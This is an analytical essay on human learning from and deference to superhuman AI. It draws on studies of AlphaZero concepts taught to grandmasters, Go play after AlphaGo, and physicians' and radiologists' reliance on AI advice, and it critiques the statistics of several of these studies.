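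In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network, which turns a chess position into a long list of numbers at each layer. In the layer they relied on most, the list has 16,384 entries. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, given by a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible.

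To find such a vector, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one that it had examined and rated clearly lower. Let z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) be the network's lists for the positions reached after t moves of the better and the worse line. They made the sum

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₁₆₃₈₄|

as small as possible, subject to the condition

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t,

leaving aside the useless solution in which every entry of v is zero. The product v · z measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so the condition picks out something that the better line has at least as much of at every step. If the point of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way.

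The positions came from AlphaZero's games and were limited to those where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would score about 61 percent against the other. Ideas that distinguish two such strong versions probably appeared late in training, so they are less likely to be known to every chess player.

The method worked fairly well on concepts that already had names. On positions held back for testing, the condition was true 99 percent of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board and 92 percent for a set of strategic themes, but only 76 percent for the features that the engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions.

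### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Many of the vectors described familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another program could learn each concept. As the student, they used the latest training version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 percent of the positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. When they instead trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, it learned much less. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

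The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues put 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games, and extracted the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k of the human directions and from k of AlphaZero's. The novelty score was

(error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions).

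The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

Some evidence suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something that human games did not. In the main layer, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions, about 5 percent more than the 7,857 for human positions, although the raw positions were about equally varied. The network therefore represents AlphaZero's games with slightly more variety, but this variety is not necessarily knowledge. A positive novelty score has the same limitation, since a grandmaster may know an idea well but seldom reach a position that calls for it.

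### Four grandmasters

Four leading players agreed to try the concepts that remained: former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, former women's world champion Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and had to find the best continuation. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and were tested on new puzzles using the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were.

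The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), reports how many answers matched AlphaZero's but does not identify which results belong to which player.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
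| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, and their combined success rate nearly doubled. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would put it seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. The number of solved puzzles can change only by whole numbers, and if each concept counts as one observation, any set of changes that fits the published counts has a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the reported figure implies.

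A more serious problem is that the study had no control group for the grandmasters, although it did compare the AI student's training with training on random positions. The grandmasters may have improved simply because seeing AlphaZero's surprising moves in 12 or 16 puzzles taught them to look for surprising moves in general. Chance also decided which puzzles came first, so the second set may have been easier for some of them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think experienced players already look for hidden ideas and would be harder to influence in this way. They call the study a proof of concept. A second group of grandmasters could have settled much of this by studying AlphaZero's lines on unrelated concepts before taking the same final test.

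### What the grandmasters learned

The players' comments give better evidence of understanding than the scores do. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move draws Black's pawn forward and leaves Black's king less secure. In one possible continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn has moved but lost if it hasn't.

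After studying the lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained that the advanced pawn would give White's pawns something to attack. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but then solved two of four new ones. The explanation and the new solutions meet both parts of the test for understanding, at least for some positions.

The grandmaster could explain individual moves, but nobody has stated the concept in a way that would let one player teach it to another. It seems to involve improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, and using small tactical threats to do so. Every strong player knows these ideas separately, but Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common, or why they form one concept for AlphaZero.

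### What the grandmasters did not learn

One concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. In the first round, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in such a position but missed some finer points of the plan, and afterwards found the solution convincing. In the last round, AlphaZero again ignored the missing material and pushed a pawn up the side of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that tried to keep the extra material. In its line, AlphaZero continued advancing the pawn and treated the rook as badly placed.

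In their notes for the final puzzles, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose something else. They were now considering moves they might not have thought of before, but they still undervalued them. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. Grandmasters learn early to control the centre, bring out their pieces and protect the king, and these principles help them decide quickly which plans deserve attention. AlphaZero never learned them as rules, and it would switch its attack from one side of the board to the other when most players would have continued on the same side.

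Some of AlphaZero's moves are also hard for a person to use. In one position it kept the queens on the board and allowed an attack on its own king, because its search had found a tactical answer. The grandmaster liked the idea but said it was hard to spot and that the attack would have been a real worry. In Michie's terms, the calculation that makes the idea safe falls outside the human window, though the idea is within it. A person who can't calculate the answer may be right to avoid the position.

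In another case, it is doubtful that the grandmaster was wrong. AlphaZero, playing Black in a drawn queen ending, chose a pawn move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster pointed out that other moves also drew without risk and gave White a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero was trained to play an opponent as strong as itself, so nothing in its training favoured those moves. The study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so its scores cannot distinguish a failure to learn from a sensible disagreement about how to beat people.

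### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The chess study covered four people for a short time. Go provides a much larger natural experiment, because databases contain professional games from long before AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and from the years after it. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game.

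They used KataGo to judge the moves. For each one, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after both. The Decision Quality Index is

100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move),

with both rates in percent. A player who chose a move that reduced his winning chances from 52 to 49 percent would score 97.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. A game that first departed from known sequences at move 10 would score 50. Scores naturally fall over time because each new game adds to the known sequences.

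Quality changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty also jumped after 2016, although it tends to fall. The next table combines the two, showing average quality in percentage points relative to ordinary moves before AlphaGo. The figures come from a regression that allowed for differences between players and between stages of the game.

| | Before | After | Change |
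|---|---|---|---|
| **First new move of a game** | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| **All other moves** | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move is small, but a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so it would add up to roughly 18 percentage points of winning chances if the opponent had not improved as well. Before AlphaGo, when professionals played a new move, it was typically worse than their usual moves, by 0.61 points. Afterwards the difference fell to 0.09.

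### How much of the improvement was copying

To test whether memorising an engine's moves could explain all this, Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the whole database. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, where memory should be of little use because 99 percent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. And it rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a player who had only memorised a sequence could no longer follow it.

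They tested the rise in novelty in a similar way. A move that looked new in the database of human games might be one that players had seen an engine make at home. So they had the program play itself to generate 600,000 moves, and added these to the record as if they dated from just before AlphaGo's victory. If players had merely been repeating such games, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

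These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely, but players could still be copying more loosely. A player can pick up a habit from an engine, such as playing shoulder hits like AlphaGo's move 37, and apply it in positions he never studied with the engine. His move may differ from KataGo's first choice and still score well even if he doesn't understand why it works, and game records do not show whether he can explain it.

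The study also used KataGo to judge the play. Professionals who train with engines will come to favour the same moves as the engines, including any mistaken ones, and KataGo would score this as improvement. The effect is probably small for ordinary openings, where KataGo is far stronger than any person and there is little sign of its trouble with rings of stones. The study also had no comparison group of professionals without access to engines. But after 66 years of slow change, a sudden improvement just as such programs appeared is hard to explain without them.

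### Passing a strategy on

Once a few people have learned something from a machine, others can learn it from them. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a strategy could survive this way after the machines were removed. They recruited 1,155 members of the public online.

In the task, players made ten moves along the links of a network, gaining or losing points on each move. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, by collecting 200 ten times. The better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach links worth 400, which could earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points. A learning program found this strategy after about five minutes of training.

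Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 groups, each with five successive generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were people. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and repeated that player's moves on four networks. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They then solved new networks on their own, and the next generation could learn from their moves.

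In the groups without machines, one person out of 600 found the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups with machines, 90 percent of the first generation of learners chose to learn from a machine. The strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of these 15 groups and died out in the other six. The first generation of learners in the machine groups earned about 405 points more than the same generation in the human groups. By the last generation, the advantage had fallen to about 229 points.

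Participants also wrote notes on how they approached the task, which the next generation never saw. In the machine groups, between 30 and 50 percent of learners in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. In the human groups hardly anyone did, except in the one group where someone had discovered the strategy. Those who mentioned it could state the reason for it and use it on networks they had never seen, so they understood it. Of the learners in the machine groups who did not mention it, at least half of the total, some had not learned the strategy, and others may have used it without being able to put it into words.

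Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery will last among people only if it is too hard for them to find alone, easy enough to learn and visibly better. A computer simulation supported this, as adding machine players helped when learners copied the most successful player available, but not when they copied one at random.

They had adjusted the task until it met these conditions. In pilot versions, people either found the strategy without help or could not learn it because it required a long, exact series of moves. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's discovery can persist among people, but not how often real discoveries would. The strategy "accept small losses early" can be stated in a sentence, and the scores made its advantage obvious. The winning method with two bishops against a knight also has an obvious advantage, but nobody has managed to state the method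 in a sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as a real example of the same difficulty. It predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, but its success has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

### When the engine has the last word

In professional chess, every expert can consult a system that is nearly always right but doesn't explain its moves. In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) studied 271 hours of commentary on world championship matches and qualifying tournaments between 2013 and 2024, along with interviews and online discussions. The highest rating any human has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while Stockfish had an estimated 3642 in April 2025. That gap implies that Carlsen at his best would score a little over one point in a hundred games against Stockfish, though this is only a rough guide because the two ratings come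 from separate pools of players.

After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, grandmasters could still improve on an engine's analysis because they judged long-term plans better. In the 2024 commentary, a former challenger for the world title recalled that about ten years earlier he would happily have taken on a supercomputer with his knowledge and an ordinary laptop, but he was no longer sure that his help would make any difference. Anicker dates the change to the arrival of AlphaZero and its successors, which were better than people at the long-term judgement that people had been contributing.

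Players now use the engine to define good play. A "mistake" is a move that lowers the engine's evaluation, and a "blunder" lowers it more. Websites give each game an "accuracy" score that measures how closely the players' moves followed the engine's evaluations. Commentators who want to praise a move that the engine rates poorly tend to call it good "practically speaking", a phrase that Anicker found 24 times. Chess once had rival schools that argued about principles, but according to Anicker there is now only one, in which every professional trains.

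Commentators at the 2013 world chess championship worked without engines, and viewers with a computer at home could see at once when the commentators were wrong. From 2014 the usual solution was a bar beside the board that shows which side the engine prefers, and by how much, but not which move it recommends. Commentators quickly withdraw an opinion when the bar moves against it. As in the grandmasters' puzzles, but during a live broadcast, they have to work out for themselves the reason for a judgement they have already accepted.

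Some ideas that chess players took from engines have become general knowledge. Older advice was to occupy the centre and avoid early pawn moves at the edge of the board. AlphaZero often advanced its edge pawns to restrict its opponents, and grandmasters adopted the idea almost immediately.

In opening preparation, by contrast, professionals memorise long sequences of engine moves, sometimes without knowing why the moves are good. They may then go wrong almost at once when an opponent plays something unexpected. In 2024 one commentator said of the gap between a player's computer preparation and his own understanding that "the disconnect is terrible". He thought the problem was that the assistant was far too strong for the person using it. Shin and colleagues looked for this problem in Go and did not find it, since professionals' replies had improved even after an opponent departed from the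 engine's moves. The two findings are compatible, because the average quality of play over thousands of games can rise while some players still go wrong in lines they have only memorised.

Some grandmasters take advantage of the problem by choosing slightly inferior moves early on, so that their opponents have to think for themselves. Anicker uses this to explain a finding by Bilalić, Graf and Vaci that elite players have recently become somewhat less precise. If he is right, a falling accuracy score may reflect better judgement about human opponents, much like the grandmaster's objection to AlphaZero's drawing move.

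Engines are better at predicting how a position would turn out with strong play on both sides, but people can still add to predictions of which positions other people will misplay. Anicker's claim that people have given up all authority over the quality of moves therefore needs qualifying. Engine evaluations are also not final, unlike tablebase results. Anicker notes that they can change with each new generation of engines, so a move that counts as a mistake today may not count as one in a few years.

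The loss of authority has not driven people out of chess. Audiences have grown, partly because the evaluation bar lets beginners see when a champion has made a mistake. A player who explains games entertainingly can earn more from videos than from tournaments. Anicker warns against expecting this elsewhere. People watch chess because they care about the players, whereas a patient wants an accurate scan result and has little reason to care who or what produced it. He expects human authority to last longer in fields such as journalism, which have no equivalent of Elo ratings to measure skill. Experts there could keep their authority without being better than the machine.

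## Whether specialists give way when the machine is right

Chess professionals rarely go wrong by accepting an engine's evaluation, because the engine is nearly always right. Doctors more often work with systems that outperform them on average but still make mistakes a doctor could catch. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports on Harvard research in which doctors and OpenAI's o1 model worked from the same notes on 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model diagnosed 67 percent of the patients correctly, compared with 50 to 55 percent for the doctors. The doctors could have benefited from the model's advice, but this comparison can't show whether they would have taken it.

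To test whether experts defer to a machine when it is right, researchers ask them for an answer, show them the machine's, and let them change their own. Experts defer when they adopt the machine's answer in place of a different one of their own. Their deference is appropriate if they adopt the machine's answer when it is right and keep their own when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this, calls rejecting correct advice "under-reliance" and accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance". An under-reliant expert has acted on a miss, meaning a failure to recognise that the machine is right, while an over-reliant expert has acted on a false alarm, meaning a mistaken belief that it is right.

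*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two rates that together measure appropriate deference: how often experts who were wrong switch to the machine's correct answer, and how often experts who were right keep their answer when the machine's is incorrect. Researchers need both, because an expert can score 100 percent on the first by always following the machine, or on the second by never following it.

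### What the pair has to get right

Suppose an expert answers 80 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a machine answers 90 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. On average, 100 questions would divide like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Expert wrong** | 18 | 2 |

They disagree on 26 questions, and the machine is right in 18 of those. Let f be the share of these 18 in which the expert follows the machine, and r the share of the other 8 in which he resists it. The number of questions the pair gets right is

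72 + 18f + 8r.

An expert who ignores the machine scores 80, and one who always follows it scores 90. An expert who judged perfectly when to follow it would score 98.

To do at least as well as the machine alone, the pair needs 18f + 8r to be at least 18, which means

f ≥ 1 − (4/9)r.

An expert who resists the machine in half the cases where it errs must follow it in at least 78 percent of the cases where it is right to do as well as the machine alone. The expert needs to follow it in only 22 percent of those cases to do better than they would without it. Between these two figures, the expert does better with the machine's help than without it, but worse than the machine alone.

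Experts and machines often find the same cases difficult, which leaves less to gain from pairing them. If both were wrong on 8 of 100 questions instead of 2, they would disagree on only 14, and the machine would be right on 12 of those. An expert who resisted half of the machine's errors in these disagreements would have to follow 92 percent of its correct advice for the pair to match the machine alone. Even with perfect judgement about whom to trust, the pair would answer only 92 questions correctly.

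### Trials with physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates among 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical texts and cites the passages it used. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

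The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64 percent) where it was right and they had been wrong. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65 percent) where they had been right and CORA was wrong. They therefore distinguished good advice from bad much better than if they had followed or refused it indiscriminately. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5 percent of all cases, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. They would have had to adopt its answer in about 82 percent of the 171 cases to match its accuracy, given how often they resisted its errors.

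The citations seemed to matter a great deal. When CORA was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer 77 percent of the time if they thought at least one passage supported it, and 34 percent of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These last two groups are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its passages more generously, so the ratings may partly reflect their trust rather than cause it.

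Professionals in another dermatology task were far less willing to change their answers. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed public data and found that when they were wrong and the advice was correct, they adopted it in only 10 percent of cases. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 85 percent of cases. In the invented example above, these rates would give the pair 80.6 right answers out of 100, hardly more than the expert alone, compared with 88.7 at the rates Chanda and colleagues found. Liu warns that people who refuse all advice can look resilient when the advice is bad, even though they gain nothing when it is good.

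Some researchers plant errors in AI suggestions to see whether physicians catch them. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the AI, but for half of the physicians, three of its suggestions contained deliberate errors. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI wrongly suggested ALS and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case.

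The physicians offered flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the physicians consulted the AI, so some may never have seen the errors. The trial does not show how much harm to expect in practice, because the researchers decided how many suggestions would be wrong.

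A more recent preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a similar trial with ChatGPT-5.1. In it, 72 physicians with AI training also worked on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group saw only the model's recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers computed the case ratings from those of three different language models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians can evidently make better use of advice when they have some idea which recommendations to doubt, though the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference.

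### From GPT-4 alone to GPT-4 in conversation

At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and half had only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so most of what the model could contribute was not reaching the answers of the physicians who used it.

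One suggestion was that the physicians did not know how to ask for it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the same cases but changed how physicians and the model worked together. A customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case independently of the physician, then listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised both sets of diagnoses. One group of the 70 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the other group gave theirs first.

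The physicians averaged 85 percent when the model answered first, 82 percent when they answered first, and 75 percent with conventional resources. The model alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores. When the physicians who had answered first saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

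Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the new way of working, because unaided physicians and the model each scored about the same in both trials. This is plausible, but the trials involved different physicians and different versions of the model, and no one randomly assigned physicians to the old or new way of working. Part of the gain when physicians went first could also have come from looking at the case a second time.

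The trial also suggested that the model's second opinion can be influenced by the physician's first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3 percent when the model had gone first. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation may just be seeing his own opinion repeated.

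Physicians with GPT-4 also scored higher in a 2025 trial of treatment and care decisions, though they took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). They did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone. In all of these trials of diagnosis and care, graders used answers that experts had written or approved, so a physician who accepted a better answer from the AI might lose marks.

### When pairs beat the better of the two

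These trials fit a pattern that researchers had already found outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23). A pair can do worse than the machine alone and still do much better than the person alone, so Martech Zone misreads this figure when it says that pairs did worse than "either working alone".

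Human-AI pairs fell short mainly in making decisions, while MIT Sloan (2024) reports more promising results for creative tasks. Pairs also did better when people outperformed the AI working alone. When the AI was better, letting a person make the final decision tended to worsen the results. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, explains this with an experiment on detecting fake reviews.

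Experts could produce this pattern simply by preferring their own answers. When an expert disagrees with the machine, he might follow its advice half the time when it is right and resist it 85 percent of the time when it is wrong. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time and he is right 80 percent of the time, the pair is right 87.8 percent of the time, less than the machine alone. If their accuracies are reversed, the same habits do much less harm, and the pair is right 91.3 percent of the time, more than either alone.

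Comparing a pair with the better of the expert alone and the AI alone is a demanding test, because an organisation may not know in advance which is better. Most of the systems in these experiments are also far out of date. But as AI systems improve, more experts will work with systems that outperform them, and that is where pairs have done badly.

### How radiologists weigh a prediction

A large experiment in radiology gives the most detailed explanation of why advice from a better system may not help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and the predictions of CheXpert, an AI system trained on 224,316 X-rays. The AI gave a probability for each condition and was more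 accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The study first appeared in July 2023, and the AI predates it.

Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 percent but did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy slightly. The AI's average effect was near zero because its predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent but did harm when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure but misled those who had been confident, usually correctly, that the condition was absent.

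To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. They assumed that the radiologist's final odds that a condition is present follow the formula

final odds = (AI's evidence)^b × (own odds)^d.

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who correctly combined this evidence with their own independent judgement would give each a weight of 1 in log odds. The estimated weights were b = 0.26 for the AI's evidence and d = 0.88 for the radiologist's own judgement. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent, and the AI's evidence should multiply them by 16. If the two sources are independent, he should end at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. With the estimated weights, he ends at about 38 percent.

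Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were unrelated to what they had seen for themselves, although both came from the same X-ray. They call this mistake signal dependence neglect. It could help explain why the AI's predictions sometimes made the radiologists' assessments worse. Giving the AI too little weight would not have that effect, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still improves.

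Radiologists can adjust their estimates in the wrong direction if they ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30 percent chance, which taken alone is evidence for the condition. But the radiologist has noticed a shadow, and when patients with such a shadow have the condition, the AI usually gives them at least 60 percent. For this patient, 30 percent is therefore a low prediction, and the radiologist should become less confident that the condition is present. If he ignores the overlap, he becomes more confident. Similarly, when the AI predicted between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates on average, where the correct calculation would have lowered them.

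Agarwal and colleagues had no external check for most of these conditions, since definitive tests often do not exist. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The results held when they constructed this standard differently, but every version relied on radiologists' judgement. The experiment therefore shows that many radiologists fail to use an AI whose diagnoses are closer than their own to the opinion of leading specialists, but it can't show what they would do with one that detected things those specialists miss.

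### Why experts resist, or give way too easily

People may distrust a machine because they have seen it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people could stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. Algorithm aversion probably wasn't the main cause in the radiology experiment, where only 16 percent of participants thought the AI was inaccurate.

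Overconfident experts would resist advice most when they feel surest of their own answer, whatever they think of the machine. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experts tended to discount even superior advice, while novices followed poor advice too readily. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain. This suggests that using advice well depends more on knowing how often one is wrong than on being good at the job. Overconfidence only partly explains the resistance, though, because the radiologists gave slightly less than full weight to their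 own evidence and far too little to the AI's.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians recognise rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The specialists may have ignored useful suggestions, or they may already have thought of them. Finding out which would require comparing their answers before and after they saw the lists, separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong.

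Doctors also have to consider how a court might judge them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had flagged the problem, jurors sided with the patient in 72.9 percent of verdicts on the bleed and 78.7 percent on the cancer, both higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. A smaller share ruled against the radiologist when researchers told them the AI's error rate.

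Doctors who feared a lawsuit would accept the AI's warnings more readily than its reassurances. Agarwal and colleagues tested an extreme version of this behaviour, in which radiologists always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. This version fitted the data worse than the researchers' own model, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

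*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used AI in practice to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They accepted negative results more readily than positive ones, though negative results may simply be easier to confirm. Later scans were more likely to support radiologists when they diagnosed a clot the AI had not found than when they rejected one it had reported. They were therefore probably too reluctant to accept the AI's positive results. But only some patients have later scans, and a doctor's first diagnosis can affect who gets one.

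Some experts trust the machine too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes automation bias as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. It reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

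| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Bihorac describes a similar effect in a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. When 457 clinicians saw systematically biased AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

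These results can be reconciled with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and each suggestion was a single rating, with no probability to indicate uncertainty. The estimates in the larger experiment are averages, but individual radiologists varied in the weight they gave the AI, and 48 percent of them became more accurate with it. An expert can also trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others, as the physicians using CORA did.

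Many doctors and teachers recommend forming one's own opinion before looking at the machine's, which should limit excessive trust. Bihorac favours this for teaching but cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI's advice gradually became less reliable. Forming an opinion first did not improve accuracy overall. A first opinion protects physicians only if they have a good reason to return to it when the machine disagrees.

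Specialists catch errors in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of its responses. According to the paper, they caught such fabrications most of the time and made fewer errors in their assessments with the model's help. A fabricated finding is easier to catch than a poor judgement, because the cardiologist can check it against the patient's test results.

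### When it is reasonable to resist

An expert who overrules a machine with a better record may be acting sensibly if he can tell which of his own answers are more reliable. In the example at the start, the expert is right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements, so he should always follow the machine if he has no way of telling them apart. But suppose he feels sure of half his answers and gets 95 percent of those right, and 65 percent of the rest, which still averages 80. The machine is right 90 percent of the time in both groups. When the two disagree, the expert is right about two times in three if he feels sure, but only about one time in six if he doesn't.

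If the specialist keeps his answer only when he feels sure, the pair scores 92.5 percent, better than the machine alone. This gain depends on his being right more often when he feels sure. If he were right 80 percent of the time whether he felt sure or not, the pair would score only 85 percent under the same policy.

A machine's average accuracy may also be a poor guide to its accuracy in a particular case, as the Go programs' failures in certain kinds of position showed. Suppose an expert knows only that the machine gets either 90 or 60 percent of cases like this one right, and considers both equally likely. He should expect it to be right 75 percent of the time. If he is right 80 percent of the time, he should keep his answer, even if the machine later turns out to have been right.

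The physicians using CORA similarly had to estimate its reliability from its answers and citations alone. The researchers had not told them that some of the answers were wrong, and never told them which ones. It would be harsh to call their resistance irrational just because a later count shows that they would have done better to copy every answer.

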